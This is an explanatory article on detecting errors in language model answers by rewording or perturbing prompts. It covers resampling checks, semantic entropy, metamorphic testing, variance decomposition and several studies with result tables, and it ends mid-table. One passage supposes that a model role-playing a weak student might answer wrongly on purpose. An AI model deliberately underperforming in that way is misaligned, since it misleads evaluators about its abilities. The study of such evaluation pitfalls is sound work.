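# Rewording and perturbing prompts to detect errors in language model answers

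## What does it mean to check an answer by changing the question?

Prompt perturbation is a family of methods for finding errors in the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A checker, human or automatic, sends the model several versions of one question that differ in wording, layout or surrounding text but share the same correct answer. If the replies contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, so the checker has a reason to distrust the original reply. The main advantage of these methods is that the checker doesn't need to know the right answer, because people mostly ask a model questions they can't answer themselves.

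A perturbation is a deliberate change to the prompt (the text the model receives) that should leave the correct answer unchanged. A paraphrase is a perturbation that rewords the question and is intended to keep its meaning. A consistency signal is agreement or disagreement among several answers, used as evidence about whether an answer is right. The older way to get this signal is resampling, which means sending the same prompt again with randomness switched on.

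### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with probability 0.36.

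Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer every time. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that in practice small differences in hardware and implementation can still change the output. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them. This adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have odds of 4 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability of the more likely token rises to about 0.94, while at T = 2 the odds shrink to 2 to 1 and its probability falls to about 0.67. As T approaches zero, sampling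 turns into greedy decoding, and people call that setting "temperature zero".

Resampling checks use this randomness to look for errors. The best-known early version is *SelfCheckGPT*, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), who assumed that facts the model has learned will recur from sample to sample, while invented ones will vary and contradict each other. For example, after "Lionel Messi is a", the model should put most of its probability on "footballer", but after "John Smith is a", the probabilities are flat and each sample may name a different profession. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, once at temperature 0 and twenty more times at temperature 1, and scored each sentence of the first passage by how well the other twenty supported it. These scores detected false sentences better than the model's own token probabilities did. *Do LLM hallucination detectors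 suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) still pairs one answer at temperature 0 with a set of varied samples at high temperature.

The assumption only covers errors that occur when the model's probabilities are spread across many answers. If the probabilities are concentrated on one answer, the samples will agree, even if that answer is false.

### One question, five wordings

In *SPUQ*, a paper that proposes a confidence score based on perturbed prompts, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example of such a peak. They asked GPT-3, a model long since superseded, "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" Jay-Z is older, so the answer is yes, but GPT-3 answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%.

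Suppose the model has a 92% chance of answering "No" each time it is sampled. Ten resamples would contain about nine "No"s, and all ten would be "No" more than 40% of the time. A resampling check would assign high confidence to a false answer. This is close to what later work calls a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats in every resample of the same prompt.

Four paraphrases of the question produced conflicting answers. The model answered "Yes" at 94% to "Before Kendrick Lamar, will Jay-Z reach the age of 60?" but "No" at 97% to a version with "hit the age of 60". It answered "Yes" to a paraphrase beginning "Is it likely that" and "No" to one beginning "Is it possible that". Only two of the four answers agree with the original, for a score of 0.50, which is no better than what chance would give on a yes-or-no question. The likelihood never fell below 83% for any wording,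 so the doubt became visible only when the answers were compared across prompts.

This example was chosen to make a point, and it is flawed because asking whether something is likely or possible is slightly different from asking whether it will happen. The other two paraphrases have less of this problem, and they also received different answers.

### What a checker can change

Rewording is the most studied perturbation, but there are others:

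- Paraphrase: the question gets new words or a new sentence structure, as above.
- Formatting and filler tokens: Gao and colleagues put line breaks, tabs, ellipses or surplus question marks before or after the question and leave its words alone.
- A changed system message: chat models receive a standing instruction ahead of the user's question, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The checker can replace "helpful" with "friendly", or send an empty message.
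- Reordered context: where the prompt includes a passage for the model to consult, the checker shuffles or reverses its sentences.
- Irrelevant detail: the checker adds a sentence with no bearing on the question.

Gao and colleagues also vary the temperature. That leaves the prompt as it was, so it belongs with resampling.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) catalogues 191 rules from the literature for how a model's output should respond to a change of input. Under most of the rules, the answer should stay the same. A minority require a different answer, for instance after someone inserts a negation, so they are not perturbations in the sense above. Cho and colleagues ran 36 of the rules on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. Paraphrasing the input broke the rule in 17% of cases, and resending the input unchanged broke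 it in 10%. The two sets of inputs were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a fair part of apparent sensitivity to wording can be random variation between runs.

### Measuring agreement, and measuring the detector

"Yes" and "No" are easy to compare, but free-text answers need a rule for when two of them mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses two-way entailment, which treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, given the question. If the question asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equivalent, but "Paris" and "a city in France" are not, because a city in France need not be Paris. In the experiments, another language model judges equivalence, sometimes too strictly. It put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so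 the method flagged a harmless difference in precision as a sign of error.

Once the answers are in groups, semantic entropy measures how scattered they are:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over the groups. Say ten samples contain "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "Lyon" three times. Counted as strings, the shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the entropy is about 1.09. Grouped by meaning they are 0.7 and 0.3, and it drops to about 0.61. If all ten meant Paris it would be 0. (This is the simple counting version. The main version weights each group by the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, which closed systems often don't reveal. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.)

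They sampled answers to one wording of the question, and they claim to detect only arbitrary errors, meaning those that change with the random seed. The method does not cover answers that are consistently wrong because of faulty training data. They mention rephrasing the question as a possible extension, and the formula can also be applied to answers from ten paraphrases.

The literature mostly uses two measures to evaluate detectors that assign such scores. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four wrong-right pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect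 detector gets 1. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, while entropy without the grouping by meaning averaged 0.691.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, answers given with 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten. The evaluator sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a lower ECE is better. Suppose a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets six right, then gives ten more with a confidence of 0.6 and gets five right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, and the ECE over all twenty answers is 0.2.

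A good ECE is weak evidence of a good AUROC, and vice versa. If half of all answers are right, a detector that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, which means it is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, which means it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### From testing programs to judging one answer

The reasoning is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses software whose output is hard to verify. For example, it is impractical to check by hand whether a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester runs the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, the program has a bug. The rule that the two distances must match is a metamorphic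 relation. Satisfying it proves very little, because a program that returned the distance 7 for every pair of points would always pass.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language systems as part of a testing method called CheckList. Its invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the output and counts how often the output changes anyway. The test works on unlabelled text. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change whether the tweet sounds pleased or angry, yet switching place names changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment service in 20.8% of cases. Swapping two neighbouring letters, a typical typo, changed it in 10.2%. The place-name test can alter the tweet's meaning because only the correct label has to stay the same.

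In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) applied the same thinking to factual knowledge. Their collection, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its network. A model should complete "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with the same name. The consistency score is the share of pattern pairs that get the same completion. Four patterns make six pairs, so if three patterns yield NBC and the fourth yields ABC, three of the six pairs agree and the score is 50%. BERT-large, one of the better models they tested, averaged 61.1%, even though it only had to choose from a fixed list of candidates.

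In the ParaRel results, BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on facts it got right with at least one pattern and 48.1% on facts it never got right. Agreement was therefore only a weak sign that the model had the fact, since nearly half of the pairs in the second group agreed on a false answer. Elazar and colleagues also report a dummy baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation, which is 100% consistent but right 23.1% of the time.

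Later models still have the problem. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B, on paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks, using deterministic decoding to exclude sampling noise. Overall accuracy typically changed by five points or less, but for up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted, for factual questions) differed from the majority grade across paraphrases. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades. With GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 16.5% of the questions changed grade, but majority-vote accuracy stayed within half a point of the original accuracy because gains and losses cancelled out.

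All of these studies grade a model, whereas someone judging a single answer runs the perturbed prompts only to learn about that answer. (One variant leaves the question alone and rewrites the answer instead. The detector in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) generates versions with the same and the opposite meaning and checks whether each is factual.) A disagreement between answers shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. In an example from Chen and colleagues' paper, a faulty search routine correctly finds the number 25 in a sorted list but misses its neighbours 18 and 40. The tester has found a real bug, even though the routine's answer for 25 was correct.

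The same thing happened with GPT-4 in Cho and colleagues' work. The model had to decide whether one sentence about a man followed from another. It correctly answered "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, but switched to "entailment" after a paraphrase. The switch revealed a real fault in GPT-4, but it would have been a false alarm if used to check the first answer. Cho and colleagues also went through 937 broken rules by hand and judged that only about 60% of them reflected a real fault in any of the answers. Anyone who treats disagreement as evidence against a particular answer therefore has to measure, on questions with known answers, how often the answer is wrong when there is disagreement.

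## Why does rewording catch errors that asking again misses?

Resampling can't expose an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are and how well existing detectors catch them. They take the model's greedy answer, then draw 15 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.5. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if any sample differs. As in semantic entropy, two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other.

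They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, which had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The questions came from two datasets, SciQ for science and TriviaQA for trivia. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Resampling therefore missed a larger share of the errors that remained in the larger models. All nine are much less capable than the models of 2026, and the trend may not have continued.

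Tan and colleagues then built two test sets for each of four models. In one, every wrong answer was a self-consistent error, and in the other, every wrong answer was an inconsistent one. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
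| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

(A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict, from the numbers a model computes internally, whether its answer is right.)

Semantic entropy was the best of the three training-free methods at detecting inconsistent errors, but slightly worse than a coin flip at detecting self-consistent ones. Across all four models and both question sets, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It can fall below 0.5 because the wrong answers in the self-consistent test set hardly vary, while some of the right answers do, so the method rates the right answers as more likely to be wrong.

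That failure follows almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors that don't vary under resampling and then tested a method that looks for such variation. I don't think this explains why the other detectors got worse, since the selection didn't put them at the same disadvantage.

 The probe works from the model's internal activity, not from repeated answers, and its AUROC still fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

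But the definition covers only one wording of the question. A model that repeats "No" 15 times to one prompt may answer "Yes" to a paraphrase, as GPT-3 did with the question about Jay-Z. Tan and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, so the case for rewording needs other evidence.

### Splitting the spread of answers in two

Each time the model answers a question, we can record a 1 if it gives a particular wrong answer and a 0 otherwise. Each wording of the question has its own probability p of producing a 1. For a single wording, the variance of these ones and zeros is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always or never gives that wrong answer.

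Now let the wording vary too. The law of total variance splits the overall spread into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | w)] + Var(E[Y | w])

Y is the recorded 1 or 0, and E stands for an average. The first term is the within-prompt variance, the spread of answers to one wording, averaged over wordings. The second is the between-prompt variance, which measures how far the average answer moves from wording to wording. In the proof, the within-prompt term is the mean of p minus the mean of p², the between-prompt term is the mean of p² minus the square of the mean of p, and the mean of p² cancels when they are added.

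Suppose the original wording and five paraphrases produce the same wrong answer with these probabilities:

| Wording | Probability of the wrong answer | Variance at that wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Paraphrase 2 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Paraphrase 3 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Paraphrase 4 | 0.15 | 0.128 |
| Paraphrase 5 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.101 |

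The total variance is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.240. The within-prompt part is 0.101, so the between-prompt part is 0.139, more than half of the total. A checker who only resamples the original wording can't measure the between-prompt part and also underestimates the within-prompt part, because the original wording happens to have a variance of only 0.048.

A check that samples five answers misses the error when all five repeat it. Five resamples of the original all repeat the error with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If the checker instead samples one answer from each of the five paraphrases, all five repeat it with probability 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.0003. Paraphrase 1 contributes very little to this improvement, since the model makes the error on it almost as often as on the original.

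*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) proves that the split also works for any set of answer categories, when each prompt has equal weight. The paper measures total spread as the probability that two answers differ when the checker picks a wording at random for each. If the example has only two possible answers, that probability is 0.48. It falls to 0.20 when both answers are to the same randomly chosen wording, and to just under 0.10 when both are to the original wording.

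All of this depends on the wordings asking the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which uses a related decomposition, requires prompt variants to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the scoring fixed. If a paraphrase asks something else, the resulting change of answer still counts as between-prompt variance, and the formula doesn't separate variance caused by ambiguity from variance caused by ignorance.

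Random variation between runs can also be mistaken for an effect of the perturbation. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance in correctness among the question, the perturbation and the individual run, but its main results omit the term for the run. The variance it attributes to the prompt is therefore an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations.

### Do real errors depend on the wording?

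Faghih and colleagues isolated between-prompt variance by turning sampling off, so the conflicting grades they found came from differences in wording.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of variation more directly. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B answered factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times with the same prompt, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5. The models gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to only 3.4% to 5.3% of questions, and were either right all six times or wrong all six times on the rest.

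They then took the questions a model had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the text around them. Some new prompts asked for accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, and some followed standard advice on writing prompts. The greedy answer became wrong for between 3.7% and 13.9% of these questions, depending on the model, the question set and the type of prompt. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

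The original prompts included three sample questions with answers and the new ones included only one, which might account for some of the new errors. Grading by exact match also adds a little noise, although a manual check of forty supposed errors found only one answer that was essentially correct.

The model often looks certain when it makes such an error. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's certainty was above the threshold in 9% to 43% of its errors on questions it could answer. In those cases, someone who resampled the bad prompt would have had little reason to doubt the answer, even though another prompt produced the right answer six times out of six.

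*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found much the same thing, with 10% to 40% of such errors above the threshold. In one of its two framings, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a weaker student named Bob answers test questions and needs only half marks to pass. The Bob prompt is poor evidence about rewording, because a model playing a weak student might give a wrong answer on purpose. The neutral prompts in *HACK* don't have that problem.

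The earlier experiment also compared three certainty measures as filters for catching errors, and the one based on the diversity of sampled answers missed the most. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow users' requests, made this worse by raising the certainty of errors. About 20% of the base version of Mistral's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of 0.9 or more.

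Some confident errors persist when the prompt is reworded. *HACK* compares pairs of prompt styles on Natural Questions and reports what share of the questions with a confident error under either style had one under both. When confidence was measured by token probability, the share was 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for same-sized random samples of errors. So rewording the prompt often removes a confident error, or at least the confidence, but a sizeable minority of these errors remain.

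### How should a checker spend a fixed number of answers?

Suppose a checker can afford six answers. They could all go to one wording, or to six wordings with one answer each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the relevant formula for a different quantity, but it holds for any average over N independently drawn prompts with M answers each:

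Variance of the average = V_between / N + V_within / (N × M)

If the total number of answers, N × M, is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks with every additional wording. With the numbers from the worked example and six answers in total, the variance of the average is 0.156 for one wording, 0.086 for two, 0.063 for three and 0.040 for six. By this measure, repeating a wording is never better than using a new one, and it is equally good only when the between-prompt variance is zero.

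Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether this helps to detect errors. They start from the observation that a language model learns to predict tokens from tokens, so it may tie an answer to a particular string of words and not to what the words mean. They call this overfitting. Their remedy is to average the model's answers over many ways of asking:

Q(c) = (1/m) × [Q(t₁) + Q(t₂) + … + Q(tₘ)]

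Here c is the meaning of the question, t₁ to tₘ are its possible wordings, and Q is the model's distribution of answers. Cox and colleagues argue that sampling paraphrases approaches this average. They picture the wordings as equal arcs of a circle, and each new paraphrase as a rotation by a fixed irrational fraction of a turn. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, such a rotation visits every arc equally often in the long run, so the average over sampled paraphrases converges to the average over all wordings.

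The circle matters little to this argument, because drawing wordings at random with equal probability would give the same result by the law of large numbers. The important assumption is that every wording has equal weight. People don't use all wordings equally often, and a paraphrasing model doesn't generate them equally often either. In the worked example, the wrong answer has an average probability of 0.40 with equal weights. If the original and paraphrase 1 each accounted for 40% of real use and the other four for 5% each, the average would be 0.77. The average is an estimate of what the model tends to answer across wordings, and nothing in the argument shows that it is correct.

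To measure the spread, Cox and colleagues avoid sorting answers into groups, since grouping treats two nearly identical answers as no more alike than two unrelated ones. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that answers with similar meanings are close together. They add up the variance over all the coordinates of the list and split the sum into a within-prompt and a between-prompt part. (They call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.)

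For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and one wording produces answers at (0, 0) and (0, 2), while another produces answers at (4, 0) and (4, 2). Within each wording, only the second coordinate varies, with a variance of 1. The averages for the two wordings are (0, 1) and (4, 1), which gives a between-prompt variance of 4 and a total variance of 5.

The prompt sensitivity ratio is the between-prompt part divided by the total, or 0.8 in this example. A model whose answers didn't depend on wording would still score above zero, because averages of a few random answers differ by chance. Cox and colleagues put this baseline at 1 divided by the number of answers per wording, so with two answers each, a ratio of about 0.5 is no evidence of prompt sensitivity.

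In their main test, GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions at temperature 1. Cox and colleagues repeated every run five times. They describe the results as calibration, but the measure is AUROC:

| Wordings × answers each | TriviaQA, embedding variance | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, embedding variance | Natural Questions, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
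| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.756 | 0.668 | 0.602 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.682 | 0.615 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.796 | 0.689 | 0.621 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.803 | 0.696 | 0.620 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.611 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.812 | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.821 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.831 | 0.711 | 0.624 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.820 | 0.720 | 0.633 |

Spreading the answers over more wordings improved results with both measures on both question sets, though only slightly on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, six answers from six different wordings scored higher (0.849) than twelve answers from a single wording (0.835). On Natural Questions, the two scored about the same. The standard deviation between runs was often around 0.01, so the dip from four wordings to six on TriviaQA may be noise.

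Cox and colleagues also compared paraphrasing with other perturbations, using six answers per question. Paraphrasing improved AUROC more than adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system message, and none of the three reduced accuracy. Raising the temperature also improved AUROC but reduced accuracy. This fits the variance account, because a higher temperature only flattens the distribution of answers to one wording.

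The benefit depended heavily on how the developer had trained the model. Cox and colleagues ran the twelve-answer test on two versions of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the chat version had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the prompt sensitivity ratio in brackets:

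| Wordings × answers each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat | Baseline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 | – |
| 2 × 6 | 0.878 (0.340) | 0.818 (0.380) | 0.783 (0.255) | 0.711 (0.321) | 0.167 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.881 (0.380) | 0.828 (0.407) | 0.781 (0.320) | 0.716 (0.365) | 0.250 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.881 (0.442) | 0.825 (0.463) | 0.779 (0.403) | 0.729 (0.439) | 0.333 |
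| 6 × 2 | 0.881 (0.528) | 0.836 (0.535) | 0.779 (0.534) | 0.731 (0.546) | 0.500 |

Rewording raised the chat version's AUROC by 0.044 on TriviaQA and 0.050 on Natural Questions, but barely raised the base version's. A plausible reason is that training on human feedback concentrates a model's probabilities on one answer per prompt. This removes the variation between repeated answers that resampling relies on, so the main remaining clue to an error is whether the answer changes when the prompt is reworded. Even with rewording, the chat version's AUROC stayed below the base version's.

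The ratios are weaker evidence than they look. To avoid dividing by zero, Cox and colleagues add a tiny constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator, so the ratio is exactly 0.5 when all twelve answers are identical. That is well above most of the baselines. If the table averages the ratio over questions, a model that gives unanimous answers more often will appear more sensitive to wording even if it isn't. The difference in AUROC between the two versions doesn't have this problem.

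### Rewording as noise around a decision

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, offer a different theory for models that decode greedily. A user of a closed model sees only its top answer and can't see how close the second most likely answer was. Yang and colleagues argue that the share of rewordings that get the same answer can reveal how close it was.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model's choice depends on one number at its last layer, the margin d. The model's probability for A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and greedy decoding picks A whenever d is above zero. Each rewording shifts the margin by a random amount u, so the model answers A when d + u is above zero. If u follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails) with centre 0 and scale 1, this also happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The share of rewordings answered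 with A therefore equals the hidden probability of A at the average wording.

For example, a margin of 1.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.75. Greedy decoding would give A every time for the average wording, but about a quarter of rewordings would produce B.

The result holds only if the shifts have exactly the right scale. If the scale is 0.5 because the rewordings change the question too little, about 90% of them get A and the checker is overconfident. If the scale is 2, only about 63% get A. Yang and colleagues found that the distribution of shifts closely matches a logistic curve for Mistral 7B on one question set, with one style of rewording. They prove the result only for two answers, but expect it to hold for questions with more answers when two are much more probable than the rest.

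Their second result adds random sampling. If sampling and rewording both add roughly logistic noise, with scales s₁ and s₂, the share of answers that are A is approximately

0.5 + (p − 0.5) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

where p is the hidden probability of A. More noise of either kind pulls the result towards 0.5. With p = 0.9 and a combined scale of 2, the share is 0.7. The approximation is only reliable near 0.5, and with a combined scale of 0.5 it would give an impossible 1.3. It also treats the original question as if it were the average wording. The self-consistent errors that rewording can catch are cases where the original is far from the average, so the formula leaves out the situation where the two kinds of noise differ most.

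In the experiments, three models answered ten rewordings of each multiple-choice question, and the most common answer became the prediction. The table compares this with sampling from the 40 most probable tokens without rewording, on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. The rewording figures are for the style that worked best for each model, which flatters them a little:

| Model | ECE, resampling | AUROC, resampling | AUROC, rewording | Accuracy, resampling | Accuracy, rewording |
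|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.133 | 0.695 | 0.931 | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.250 | 0.730 | 0.830 | 0.612 | 0.535 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.060 | 0.865 | 0.893 | 0.557 | 0.524 |

Mistral's ECE under resampling is almost the same as its error rate of 0.132, which happens when nearly all samples agree and confidence is close to 100% on every question. Rewording improved Mistral's AUROC by 0.236. Llama 2 13B was much better calibrated under resampling, which suggests that its samples already varied, and rewording improved its AUROC by only 0.028. This fits the variance split, which predicts that rewording helps more when resampled answers vary less.

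But rewording also lowered accuracy, by more than eleven points for Mistral. This may explain some of the AUROC gain. When the model gets a question wrong only after rewording, its answers tend to be scattered, and such errors are easy to detect. The Brier score also reflects accuracy. It sums the squared differences between the probability given to each option and the truth, so lower is better. On ARC-Easy, Mistral scored 0.255 with resampling and 0.297 with rewording.

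Yang and colleagues also compared rewording with the probabilities that the models assigned to the options. Rewording had the better AUROC in all nine combinations of model and question set, but the models' own probabilities had the better Brier score in seven. These results support using rewording to decide whether to trust the original answer, and they count against replacing that answer with the majority vote.

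### Errors attached to the meaning

Suppose that all six wordings in the worked example produce the wrong answer with probability 0.95. The total variance is then 0.048, all of it within prompts and none between them. Five paraphrases would all repeat the error with probability 0.77, the same as five resamples. An error that persists across wordings in this way is called a prompt-agnostic error, and adding more paraphrases will not reveal it.

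A model might make such an error because it has learned the false claim itself, not just a bad response to one phrasing. Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later training, but they did not test this. A related problem is that a model that consistently applies what it has learned will also apply its misconceptions consistently. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a medical case study, models that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were also more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance.

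This limit may matter more for stronger models. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini almost always gave the same answer to rephrased versions of a yes-or-no question on a synthetic task, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. If that holds for ordinary questions, newer systems will show smaller gains from rewording than the large ones seen with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

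Wording still affected GPT-4.1's answers. In Faghih and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, its majority answer across paraphrases was right 93.6% of the time, while its accuracy on individual wordings averaged 89.7%. The two figures would be equal if it had given the same answer to every version of a problem. Flawed paraphrases could explain part of the gap.

A second model can sometimes catch errors that paraphrases miss, which is why SAC3, a detector from 2023, compares answers across models as well as across wordings. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Llama 3.1 70B is larger and probably answers more of the questions correctly, so two models of similar ability might share more errors.

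## How are equivalent paraphrases made and checked?

A paraphrase is useful for checking a model's answer only if it keeps the question's correct answer and changes the wording enough to affect what the model writes. These requirements conflict because any change in wording risks changing the question's meaning.

### Templates, back-translation and rewriting rules

The most controlled method is to write the variants by hand. In Elazar and colleagues' ParaRel collection, each sentence pattern has a gap for the subject, so a person can check a pattern once and use it for every fact that fits. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a detector on 500 questions built from one pattern, which asked whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college. A single alternative pattern, such as "Did any senator from North Dakota graduate from MIT?", would reword all 500. But most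 questions people ask a chatbot don't fit a prepared pattern.

Back-translation, which works on any sentence, translates the question into another language and back again, usually changing some of the wording. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses this method to train a small detector. The finished detector does no translation, so it runs no slower. Using several intermediate languages can produce several paraphrases, but the checker has little control over what changes. Finnish, for example, has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so translating a question through it can change which person the question is about.

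Yang and colleagues wanted rules simple enough for an ordinary user to remember. They tested four, and had each model apply them to its own questions after seeing one worked example. The table averages their results over three models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, with greedy decoding for the answers:

| Rule | What changes | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword | Words, through synonyms | 0.769 | 0.106 | 0.501 |
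| Rephrase | Sentence structure, sometimes words too | 0.786 | 0.128 | 0.491 |
| Paraphrase | The whole sentence, often heavily | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.486 |
| Expansion | Extra context or detail | 0.798 | 0.097 | 0.486 |

Yang and colleagues recommend expansion and rewording. Expansion has the highest average AUROC. Rewording, which substitutes synonyms, has the lowest but does better on calibration, so these results don't support choosing it to rank answers by how suspicious they are. All four rules also reduce accuracy, which averaged 0.604 on the original questions.

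Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from bad paraphrases. One question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the answer is saliva in the mouth. Llama 2 13B's expansion instead asks which part has the "most significant logic-based influence" on breaking food down before the body absorbs it. This drops the word "first", so saliva is no longer clearly the right answer.

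Mistral 7B's version under the "paraphrase" rule contains two questions, when the changes begin and where they begin. The worked example in that prompt has the same fault. It turns a question about which skin surface produces the most heat into one about how to produce heat and which part of the skin works best. Mistral may have copied the pattern from the example.

### Asking a language model for paraphrases

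Most recent work prompts a general-purpose model to write the paraphrases, and the instructions can be very short. Zhang and colleagues ask only for k semantically equivalent questions. Gao and colleagues ask for k ways to paraphrase the text and require that a question remain a question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) use a longer list of conditions to produce about 265,000 paraphrases from six sets of multiple-choice questions. Faghih and colleagues request one paraphrase at a time and vary the instruction.

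| Source | Model that writes | Paraphrases per call | Added conditions | Treatment of bad paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
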